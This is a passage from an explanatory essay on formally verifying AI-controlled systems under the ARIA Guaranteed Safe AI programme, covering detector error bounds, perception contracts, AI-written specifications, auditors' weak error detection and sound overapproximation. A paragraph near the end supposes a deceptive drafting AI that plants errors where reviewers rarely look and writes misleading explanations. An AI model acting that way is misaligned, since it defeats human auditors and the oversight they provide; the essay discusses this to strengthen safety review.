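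The 2024 plan did not entirely exclude hidden variables. Dalrymple's list of tasks for the programme's machine-learning area included discovering "compressed latent representations for data", which are variables that a machine derives to summarise measurements efficiently. People might audit the equations containing such a variable and still not know what it stands for.

Human-written variables can make the problem much easier, though they do not remove it. Researchers have to work out what a hidden variable represents, but they can test a network that fills in a named variable by showing it photographs that people have labelled and counting the errors. This works well for questions that people can answer, such as whether someone was on the crossing, but badly for an injury that depends on what would otherwise have happened, because nobody can supply the correct labels.

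### A detector that misses one person in 10,000

A simple calculation shows how much the link to data can matter. Suppose a verifier has proved that when a vehicle has registered a person, the chance that it hits them is at most 1 in 1,000,000 per encounter. Its detector fails to register 1 person in 10,000. If every miss could end in a collision, the most the engineers can claim is

P(hit) ≤ P(registered) × P(hit if registered) + P(missed) × 1

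= 0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001

≈ 0.000101

or about 1.01 in 10,000. The detector contributes 100 times as much to this bound as the part with the proof. A proof ten times as strong would reduce the total only to 1.001 in 10,000, while a detector ten times as good would reduce it to 1.1 in 100,000.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, (1 − δ)ε + δ, where δ was the chance that reality falls outside the model. Engineers can estimate this δ, unlike the earlier one, by counting how often a detector misses people.

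The worst case may be too pessimistic. A detector processes many images per second, so it may detect someone in the next image whom it missed in the last, and some people will step out of the way. If only 1 miss in 100 led to a collision, the detector and the controller would contribute equally to the risk of collision, which would total about 2 in 1,000,000. But the 1 in 100 figure would need its own evidence.

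Engineers could also add a second detector. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that if two redundant components each fail at most 1 time in n, and fail independently, both fail together at most 1 time in n². They suggested this might apply to object detection with different sensors, such as cameras and radar. If two detectors each missed 1 person in 10,000 independently, both would miss the same person 1 time in 100 million, and the total would fall to about 1.01 in 1,000,000.

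That result depends heavily on the assumption that the two detectors fail independently. Suppose instead that the second detector misses 1 in 100 of the people the first one misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both. The chance that both miss someone is then 1 in 1,000,000, which is 100 times the figure for independent detectors. Engineers can combine the proof and the measured error rates in one calculation, but the answer will depend on conditions they have to establish by observation.

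### Specifying the whole vehicle

Proving the detector correct as well would require a formal specification of what it should do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what that specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. A sorting program is easy to specify because it only has to return the same items in order. A detector should output "person" exactly when the image shows a person, but this uses the concept that a formal definition has to supply, and nobody knows how to write that concept as a condition on pixels. Seshia and colleagues thought that writing specifications for machine-learned components was hard and perhaps, for some tasks, impossible.

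They proposed that engineers leave the detector without a specification and instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. Such a specification is easy to write down and doesn't refer to any learned component. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit built on the same principle. It connects the perception component to a simulated vehicle and surroundings, and analyses whether the whole system meets its specification.

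Dalrymple and colleagues adopted this reply, and it answers critics who think that a car's safety can't be specified until somebody formally defines a person. But a proof that the car keeps its distance still needs an assumption about how the distances the car estimates relate to the real ones. Seshia and colleagues themselves noted that the requirement comes with a set of sensors that the vehicle must use to check its own compliance. If those sensors miss an object, the car will calculate that it is keeping a safe distance while driving towards the object.

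### Perception contracts

Researchers have since found ways to state that assumption precisely. One is a perception contract, which gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state. For example, it might say that when the car in front is 30 metres away, the network's estimate will be between 27 and 33 metres. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M by two conditions. Write h for the perception system, g for the controller, f for the physics of the car and R for a set of safe states. The conditions then amount to:

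- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every state x in R and every environment e under consideration.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

Correctness means that the car stays safe whenever perception satisfies the contract. Earlier researchers had proved this mathematical claim for systems such as lane-keeping. Conformance means that perception does satisfy the contract. Those researchers could only check this on samples of data, because the network and its dependence on the weather were too complicated to analyse. Even the list of environments depends on experts, who must decide which factors, such as fog or lighting, matter most.

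Miao and colleagues ran the contract backwards so that they could use it while a car is driving, when the true state is unknown. Their software takes the network's estimate and works out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 metres but the true distance could be as little as 22, the controller brakes as if it were 22. The backward contract came from another neural network trained on data, so it might not conform either.

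Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather and road conditions, with a widely used object detector, YOLO, and a lane-finding network. The correction kept the vehicle safe in 33 (73%) of 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated safety, and made the corrected journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to failures of conformance. The improvement is useful, and the remaining failures seem to lie in the part of the argument that rests on data.

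### Putting a measured detector into the proof

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, came closer to the detector calculation above. They studied automatic emergency braking for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The verifier needs the probability of detection at each distance, which they estimated in three steps.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bands, for example 5 metres wide.
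2. Count how often the detector succeeds in each band, and calculate a confidence interval for its success rate.
3. Widen the interval, because the detector may do better at the near end of a band than at the far end. A curve fitted to all the data gives the amount.

The verifier then uses the whole interval for each band instead of a single figure. To be 95% confident that every interval is right, researchers need more than 95% confidence in each one. With 50 bands, for instance, each interval needs 99.9% confidence, because 50 separate 0.1% chances of error could add up to 5%.

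Cleaveland and colleagues ran CARLA, a driving simulator, 500 times with the car approaching at a constant 6 metres per second, and collected 181,000 data points. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true chance of a collision was between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence. For every band width they tried, the range of safety probabilities from their method included this one. An earlier method, which used single figures without confidence intervals, never produced a range that included the true value.

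The braking system was unsafe, but the experiment tested whether a model built from data could represent it faithfully, and here it did. The guarantee assumes that the detector's success rate varies within each band by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues reported that this "largely" held in their case studies and left the theory for later. The obstacle was also always a red Toyota Prius. The mathematics does not extend the measured rates to a pedestrian in the rain, so engineers would have to collect new data for that.

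*Scenario-based Compositional Verification* handles changing conditions by building a separate probabilistic model of perception for each one. This avoids averaging a detector's good performance in sunshine with its poor performance at night, but engineers have to know which conditions to separate.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

A technique called conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. In its simplest form, researchers measure the error in N calibration runs, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position

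(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as their bound. The error in a new run will be within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error. The method works for any network, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run could just as well have been one of the old ones.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines bounds on perception error with reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach. Perception errors often depend on where the system is, so the paper divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound.

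One of their tests was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, used half to choose the regions and set the bounds, and tested on the other half. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of test runs, against a target of 95%. The calculated set of reachable states was about a fifth smaller than with the best competing method. An overly large set can make a safe system look dangerous. But verification took 256 hours, compared with 48.

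In the proof, Geng and colleagues also treated the car's physics as known. That is reasonable for Mountain Car, where two short equations define the physics, but less so for a real vehicle. In their other test, with a tenth-scale racing car, they assumed that the tyres never slip.

A 95% bound also falls far short of what people want for road safety. It allows the errors in 1 run in 20 to exceed the bound, and in the worst case each of those runs could end in an accident. By the formula above, a finite bound for all but 1 run in 1,000,000 needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. A simulator might provide that many, but the result would then apply only to runs in the simulator. On real roads, exchangeability can fail even if the car never changes. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

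The safety system itself can also change the data. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues used a small simulated robot to stand in for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They collected 5,500 images and divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 15 states. Their network returns a *set* of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99%. A "shield" then permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. If the set includes states both left and right of the centre line, the shield blocks any turn that would be dangerous in either case.

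When Scarbro and colleagues required more confidence, the network returned larger sets of possible states and the aircraft left the taxiway less often. But the aircraft also got stuck more often, because no action was acceptable in every state in the set. A real aircraft could then stop and call a human operator, which is safe on a taxiway but not in the air.

They could not prove the guarantee they wanted for each action. The proof would require the calibration images to come from the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees, but the shield changes how the aircraft moves, and therefore what it sees. They suggested collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, and left to future work whether this would establish the guarantee.

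Researchers using a simulator can score every estimate exactly, because the simulator records the robot's true position. Engineers who calibrate a detector on a real road have to compare its output with human labels or another instrument's readings, which can also be wrong.

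## Who writes the model and what human auditors can check

If the capacity of an undersea cable is set too high in a grid model, a proof checker will accept certificates that depend on the wrong figure. Dalrymple relied on teams of human auditors to catch mistakes like this. The auditors have to answer at least four separate questions.

| Question | Example for an electricity grid | Where the answer comes from |
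|---|---|---|
| Can people understand the model? | Do readers know which power cuts count as a "blackout"? | Tests of readers |
| Is it consistent? | Does the cable have the same capacity throughout the model? | Mostly software |
| Do its assumptions fit the evidence? | Can the cable really carry 500 megawatts? | Measurements and records |
| What has it left out? | Could someone attack the control room? | Knowledge from outside the model |

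Formal semantics helps most with understanding and consistency. Each term has one definition, which readers can look up, and software can search the definitions for contradictions. This matters because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. If the cable's capacity is 500 megawatts in one part of the model and 600 in another, a logically valid proof can conclude that the grid never has a blackout.

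Auditors can also see from an exact statement what to measure, though they still have to find the cable's test records. Exact statements help least with omissions, such as the moon at Thule. A commenter on Dickson's post gave a software example, in which a program sends a series of harmless-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, a specification would have to cover every way the program could damage the rest of the world.

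Dalrymple raised a related problem in a footnote to the 2024 thesis. Even a fully transparent model has free parameters, he wrote, and in areas such as crime both the parameters and the structure can encode bias in "hard-to-notice ways". For example, a model might use arrests to measure crime. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, they will probably make more arrests there for the same number of offences, and the model will recommend still more patrols there. An auditor could understand every equation and confirm that the model fits the arrest records, but would also need some knowledge of how police come to make arrests to notice the bias.

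### Dickson's Limitation 4

Dalrymple expected AI "copilots" to draft the models under expert supervision. Dickson doubted that AI could help enough with this, arguing in his Limitation 4 that major AI support "will come with artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it comes at all", which would be too late. He agreed that better AI would help people prove theorems, but he thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification, where he saw much less evidence that AI would soon transform the work. He argued that even artificial general intelligence would only match a human expert, and that experts had already spent something like millions of hours on biological modelling and brain scanning without getting close to what formal verification would need.

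This argument is strong where the obstacle is missing data, since extra experts cannot model a brain that nobody has scanned. It is weaker where the obstacle is labour, as with a power grid. Engineers already understand a grid's lines and substations, and cheap expert-level help could let them describe them all much faster.

Ammann replied that the approach does not have to wait for superintelligence. She expected modelling assistants, similar to those programmers already use, to suggest parts of a model, propose edits, and look for counterexamples that would surprise the human expert and so reveal a gap or mistake. She did not want to automate modelling completely, because that would expose people to the AI's errors and possibly to deliberate deception. Human experts would stay in charge, and the models would ideally remain fully auditable.

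Both sides expected AI to get better at proving, and it did. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) reported in *A benchmark for vericoding* that AI's success rate at verification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

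Dickson was right that specification would lag behind. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a major bottleneck" to producing formally correct code, but also provides evidence against his claim that major help would have to wait for superintelligence. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small AI model, with 27 billion parameters, to write specifications for programming exercises in the proof language Lean. Given four attempts at each of 300 test exercises, the model produced at least one acceptable specification for 84.3% of them, compared with 14.3% before the training. A specification counted as acceptable if it passed a set of test cases and a review by other AI models.

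These exercises are much easier to specify than a power grid, let alone the human body, which was one of Dickson's main examples. So the result refutes Limitation 4 for small programs but provides little evidence about world models.

### How often AI writes the wrong specification

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the automatic translation of what people want into checkable specifications "intent formalization". In *Intent Formalization* (2026), he illustrates the difficulty with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and he considers checking specifications the central bottleneck.

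Researchers can still test a specification on examples with known answers. It is too strict if it rejects a right answer, and too loose if it accepts one that has been altered to be wrong. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed it was too loose. An empty list satisfies both conditions, so a program that always returned one would have passed.

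Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, looked for such errors on a larger scale. They had five language models write specifications, with programs and proofs to match, for 762 tasks in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. This gave them 13,716 files. Verus accepts a file if the program provably meets the specification, however bad the specification is. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore applied three further checks to the accepted files:

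- whether the specification was trivial, for example because it allowed any output at all;
- whether it gave the right verdicts on known inputs and outputs;
- whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks without a flag. One AI-written specification was for a program that picks a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the program could have returned [9] and still met the specification.

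The true error rate may be lower than 57.7%, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ. Errors in the reference specifications also caused some of the failures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found probable defects in 36. When they restored a missing guarantee to one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent.

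Wang, Yuan and colleagues found a lower error rate in their own data, after much heavier filtering. They had AI write each specification in two versions, one that describes a correct answer and one that a computer can run on test cases. After the specifications had passed tests and review by AI judges, the researchers proved that the two versions agreed. They then reviewed 300 exercises by hand and found errors in 21. In nine cases, both versions contained the same misreading of the exercise, so a valid proof that they agreed did not expose the error. The reviewers also missed at least one error, which the team found when it tried to prove that the programs met their specifications.

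AI can do much worse when its source material is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on written requirements paired with programs that violated them. Each model wrote a specification that followed the requirement and exposed the program's fault in only about a quarter of cases. Engineers who asked AI to model a grid would probably give it existing control software and old documents, which may contain mistakes.

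### How well people spot a wrong specification

The plan depends on people catching these errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's output was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct output.

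The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. The difference in accuracy was greatest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, with each element listed once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct.

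Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. Programmers who read an explanation that left out part of the assertion did worse than those who read an exact one. They were also more confident than those who had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). These results are worrying for any plan in which one AI both drafts a model and summarises it for the auditors.

For safety, a specification that is too loose is usually the more dangerous mistake, because it allows harmful behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues also asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion described its function. For the correct assertions, they compared these ratings with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the assertion could catch. The correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the programmers had only a slight sense of which assertions were looser.

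An earlier experiment used a language closer to the ones engineers use for autonomous systems. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes what must be true at which times. The formulas restricted how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win. Auditors have a similar task, because they must work out what a specification permits.

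Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been right 50% of the time. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also showed some formulas as indented English and others as decision trees, but neither format made a significant difference. They then searched the literature for claims that people can interpret formal specifications of this kind. They found 25 papers, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

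A professional auditor with weeks to work and software to help should do better than a volunteer answering a survey. The hand review by Wang, Yuan and colleagues found 21 faulty exercises. But participants in both experiments were biased towards accepting, which would make an auditor more likely to miss faults, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Other studies are more favourable, but they measured different things. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants rated how well 70 specifications captured a program's purpose. These ratings cannot show whether the participants would have noticed an error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made seven master's students faster and more successful on verification tasks in Dafny. But the exercises came with tests that passed only if the specification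 was right, and nobody can supply a complete set of such tests for a grid. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found a contrast between how much students thought ChatGPT had helped them and how correct their specifications were.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment that would come closer to testing whether readers notice omissions. Readers will be given five specifications, each in two formal languages, and asked questions about them. One question about each specification will deliberately have no answer in the text. The researchers will also make one clause wrong to catch anyone who answers from memory.

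### What audit tools can reveal

In the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann wrote that ARIA wants tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let them trace where particular choices came from. These tools belong to TA1.3 in both the 2024 and 2026 numbering.

**Counterexamples and edge cases.** Suppose a specification defines a blackout as a single fault that cuts off more than 10,000 homes. A tool could show auditors an evening when five faults each cut off 9,000 homes but the model recorded no blackout. They would see that the definition was wrong without working through the formula.

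There is some evidence that concrete examples help more than explanations. Kaufman and colleagues watched ten more people think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where someone decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example it handled badly, but usually only to confirm an existing suspicion. A tool could supply such examples before anyone suspected an error.

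Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does something similar. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and tested judgments of programs rather than specifications. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows examples of what a temporal-logic formula allows. Its developers found it useful for their own work on driving scenarios, even though they were already trained in logic.

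An ordinary solver can only construct examples from the states in the formal model. At Thule, it could have combined missiles and radar echoes in every possible way without producing an example that included the moon. A language model is trained on text about much more than the formal model contains, so its suggestions might well include checking whether the moon reflects radar. AI could therefore be a real help in finding omissions, but the auditors would have no way to tell what was missing from its list of suggestions.

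Software can record which assumptions a proof uses and remove them one at a time to see whether the proof still works. If the proof fails without the assumption that two transformers break down independently, auditors know to look for evidence that they do. This could reveal an assumption that auditors had missed among hundreds of pages. It would not find one that nobody had written down, such as the assumption that no one will attack the control room.

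**Version control.** Ammann wants the software to keep every branch of a model's development, including the dead ends. When two people make incompatible changes, it should identify the constraint those changes violate. Auditors could then discover, for instance, that an AI assistant raised the cable's capacity from 500 to 550 megawatts in March, and ask why. But they could not tell from the history which figure was right. Ammann writes that any theorem in the planned database will be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and the cable's capacity is one of those axioms.

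**Diagrams.** Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, modelling software from the Topos Institute, a research organisation working on applied category theory (the mathematics of how structures relate and combine). Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) explains that a model in CatColab is a formal object and that its diagrams are views of that object. A diagram therefore cannot become inconsistent with the mathematics, as it can when an engineer draws it in one program and writes the equations in another.

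A later post, Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024), contrasts declarative models with "analysis recipes", which are programs that carry out a calculation, such as solving a differential equation numerically. An auditor of a recipe has to separate assumptions about the grid from choices about how to do the calculation. A declarative model contains only the assumptions, so there should be less to check.

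CatColab was at an early alpha stage in May 2025, according to Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025), though several people could already edit a model together in real time. Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, presented work on connecting it to physics simulation software. According to its *CatColab* page, Topos Institute aims to make the system open to everybody "from citizen to scientist" and let people add what they know in whatever form suits them, from plain language to differential equations.

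A diagram of a grid might have boxes for weather, demand and the undersea cable. Storms can damage the cable, so an engineer could easily notice that no arrow runs to it from weather. A missing term in an equation is harder to see. But the diagram would not show that the cable's capacity was wrong, and a missing box is as easy to overlook as a missing variable. Siu and colleagues' result for decision trees is also a reason not to assume that diagrams help. None of the user studies above tested CatColab.

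### Whether a smaller trust base is easier to check

Ammann acknowledges in the 2026 thesis that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Concentrating it lets reviewers spend all their time on the specification. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' test set, the median proof that a program met its specification was about 160 lines long, and nobody has to read those lines once Lean has checked them.

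But even a trust base much smaller than the whole system can be very long, especially if AI drafts it. Suppose AI writes a grid model with 10,000 definitions, each about as hard to check as one of the programming exercises. Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent a little over two minutes on each exercise. At that pace, one person could read the whole model in about 370 hours, or nine working weeks, which is feasible for a national grid.

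Catching the errors is harder. Suppose 3% of the definitions are wrong, which is the rate of shared misunderstandings (9 in 300) that Wang, Yuan and colleagues found after their automated checks. Then

errors left = 10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − share caught)

A reviewer who caught 49% of the 300 errors would miss 153, and an excellent reviewer who caught 95% would miss 15. Two reviewers who each caught 49% would together miss about 78 if their misses were independent, but reviewers tend to miss the same things. An error as deceptive as the one with the duplicates, which 10% of programmers spotted, would get past ten independent reviewers about 35% of the time.

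The real numbers for a grid could be very different, and many errors would be harmless. If the model understates a cable's capacity, for instance, the controller will usually just be too cautious. But the example suggests that auditors will need to catch a much larger share of the errors, as well as having less to read.

Engineers can also make the model shorter. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant, a property that always holds across a whole program module, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. A grid model could state once that the current flowing into any junction equals the current flowing out, instead of repeating an equation for every junction. But no general rule can supply the capacity of each cable, so the model would still need a long list of separate facts.

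It also matters whether the AI that writes the draft is trustworthy. An honest assistant would not try to hide its mistakes, but a deceptive one could put an error where reviewers are least likely to look and write an incomplete explanation that makes them more confident. The proof checker would not catch that error. Ammann writes that the programme assumes AI can greatly speed up the work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but that how much it helps still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

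A partial remedy would be to have different AI systems draft the same model separately and show people the cases where the drafts disagree, much as TiCoder does with programs. This could expose a mistake or deception in one draft, but not a misunderstanding common to all of them. Systems trained on the same papers and manuals may well share some misunderstandings.

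## Proving safety with a model that is cautious rather than exact

Ammann's main technical reply to the critics, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model does not have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Such a model can contain errors like the understated cable capacity, which make a controller too cautious but not unsafe.

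Let R be the set of trajectories (histories of the system's state over time) that can really happen, M the set that the model allows, and S the set of safe ones. Writing A ⊆ B for "everything in A is also in B", the argument is

if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S

The verifier proves that every behaviour the model allows is safe (M ⊆ S). Engineers need evidence that the model allows every behaviour the real system can produce (R ⊆ M). An exact model would require the stronger claim that the model allows those behaviours and no others (R = M).

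Consider an invented example, a tank of liquid with a heater. Let x(t) be its temperature in degrees above the surrounding room after t minutes. Each minute the tank loses a tenth of this excess heat, the heater adds u degrees, and disturbances such as sunlight add w:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u + w

The heater can add at most 3, the engineers believe that w never exceeds 1, and the tank is dangerous above 50. If the tank starts at or below 40, a minute later it is at most 0.9 × 40 + 3 + 1 = 40. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the tank never exceeds 40. This limit is (3 + 1)/0.1, the temperature at which the heat lost each minute equals the most the tank can gain. The proof covers infinitely many trajectories without simulating any of them, and it works for any controller, including a black-box AI.

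Ammann explained the reply with two terms from formal methods. A model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true, and *complete* if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs soundness but not completeness. If sunlight never actually adds more than 0.4, the tank would never exceed 34. Nobody could prove that from the model, but "never exceeds 40" would still be true and would be enough for the guarantee. In Ammann's own example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 can be accurate without being exact.

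A sound model can also leave out detail, and Dalrymple and colleagues defined a "sound abstraction" that allows for this. For instance, a model could record only which ten-degree band the tank's temperature is in. It would be sound if, wherever the temperature is within that band, the next real temperature falls in a band that the model allows next. Such coarse models can cause false alarms, because a verifier may reject a safe controller over a dangerous trajectory that exists only in the model.

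### Dickson's objection about initial conditions

Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even a good model is useless without detailed and complete data about the world's initial state. He wrote that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. According to his Limitation 3, the data needed for strong guarantees will not be available for most AI threats in the near term. His main evidence was a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He also complained that Dalrymple and colleagues mentioned the problem only in a footnote and proposed no solution.

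Ammann replied that complete data would be critical for a deterministic model, which predicts a single trajectory from a single starting point. A model that allows many trajectories can begin from a set of starting points. The proof about the tank used only one fact about the start, that the temperature was at most 40 degrees. A thermometer accurate to within 5 degrees could establish this with any reading up to 35, without anyone measuring the currents in the liquid.

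This is a good reply for systems like the tank, where differences in starting conditions fade. Two such tanks that start 10 degrees apart and receive the same heat will be only 0.05 degrees apart after 50 minutes. But in some systems, including the weather, small differences grow. If the factor in the tank's equation were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the 10-degree difference would grow to more than 1,000 degrees in the same time. A sound model of such a system could still exist, but its range of predictions would soon include both safe and dangerous outcomes. Dalrymple's condition that early applications be "predictable in principle" excludes these cases, so Limitation 3 still applies to systems that fail his condition. Viruses and human bodies, which Dickson cared about most, raise further difficulties.

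### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose real disturbances sometimes reach 2.5, perhaps in a heatwave. With the heater at full power, the tank can approach (3 + 2.5)/0.1 = 55 degrees. If it starts at 40, it can pass the limit of 50 in the eleventh minute. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on R ⊆ M, which is false in this case.

The engineers can restore soundness by letting w go up to 3 in the model. To keep the tank within 50, they then need (u + 3)/0.1 ≤ 50, so they have to cap the heating at 2. The table gives the results for this and other choices.

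| Largest disturbance in the model | Most heating the proof permits | Temperature from that heating alone | Highest temperature if disturbances reach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If the factory needs the heater to hold the tank at 25 degrees, the first model allows this but is false, and the last two are true but rule it out. Only a bound of 2.5 is both true and useful, and the engineers would have to know the tank well to choose it. So the critics' complaint that matching the model to the world is the hard part applies to cautious models too, although engineers have some room for error.

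A controller that reads a thermometer can heat more than the fixed caps in the table suggest. If disturbances can reach 3, it can heat at the full rate of 3 whenever the tank is at or below 48.8 degrees, because 0.9 × 48.8 + 3 + 3 is just under 50. Above that, it reduces the heating to 2. On a day without disturbances, the tank can then stay at 30, as it could under the narrowest model. Ammann described a general design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier checks only that an advanced controller never takes the system to a state from which a simpler, more conservative controller could not recover it. The verifier may then have to check only a couple of steps ahead.

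But the guarantee now also depends on the thermometer. And if disturbances can exceed 5, no controller can help, because the disturbances can push the tank past 50 even with the heater off.

The engineers may also be wrong about something they never listed as uncertain. Suppose deposits build up on the tank's surfaces, known as fouling, and gradually slow the loss of heat, so the factor of 0.9 becomes 0.93. Every disturbance is still at most 1, but the ceiling in the original proof rises from 40 to (3 + 1)/0.07, or about 57.

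A margin for one error sometimes covers another by luck. Below 50 degrees, the fouling adds at most 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 degrees per minute, the same effect as an extra disturbance of that size. If real disturbances stay below 1, a model that allows for disturbances of up to 3 covers both. But if the engineers chose 3 because real disturbances reach 2.5, the margin is too small. Even with the heating capped at 2, the fouled tank could approach (2 + 2.5)/0.07, or about 64 degrees.

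More careful engineers might list both uncertainties from the start, allowing disturbances up to 3 and a factor as high as 0.95. But disturbances alone could then take the tank to 3/0.05 = 60 degrees, so nobody could prove it safe even with the heater off. Two reasonable margins make even this one-variable model useless. A model of a national grid would have thousands of uncertain quantities, and its engineers could not get a useful proof by assuming that all of them take their worst values at once.

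### Combining known and unknown probabilities

Engineers can often avoid that assumption if they know how often something happens. Suppose the tank's records show that disturbances never exceed 2.5 and exceed 1 during at most one minute in 10,000, but nobody knows whether those minutes tend to cluster. A world model that uses a set of distributions can specify how often those minutes occur without assuming when.

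The extra disturbance, beyond the 1 that the original proof covers, is at most 1.5, so its average is at most 1.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00015 degrees per minute. The tank accumulates heat, so this raises its average temperature by at most 0.00015/0.1 = 0.0015 degrees. To pass 50, the tank has to be more than 10 degrees above the old ceiling of 40. If it were there more than 0.015% of the time, the average rise would be larger than 0.0015. Therefore

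P(tank above 50 at any given minute) ≤ 0.0015/10 = 0.00015

for every distribution in the set, with the heater at full power. If the engineers had instead assumed that the bad minutes occur independently, they would have calculated a risk of practically zero, because the tank needs at least 11 of them close together to overheat. A heatwave could easily produce 11 in a row.

Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simpler way to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and one-minute steps, this lower bound is 87% for a day and 36% for a week. The calculation counts every model error as a possible disaster, but the tank can stay safe through several minutes of errors.

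Part of the programme is developing a language for calculations like these. According to ARIA's programme page, the theory teams in TA1.1 (in the 2024 numbering) look for ways to represent different sources of uncertainty, so that people can later "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application. The page lists 15 active projects and 7 closed ones. Sam Staton, a computer scientist at Oxford, leads one of the active projects.

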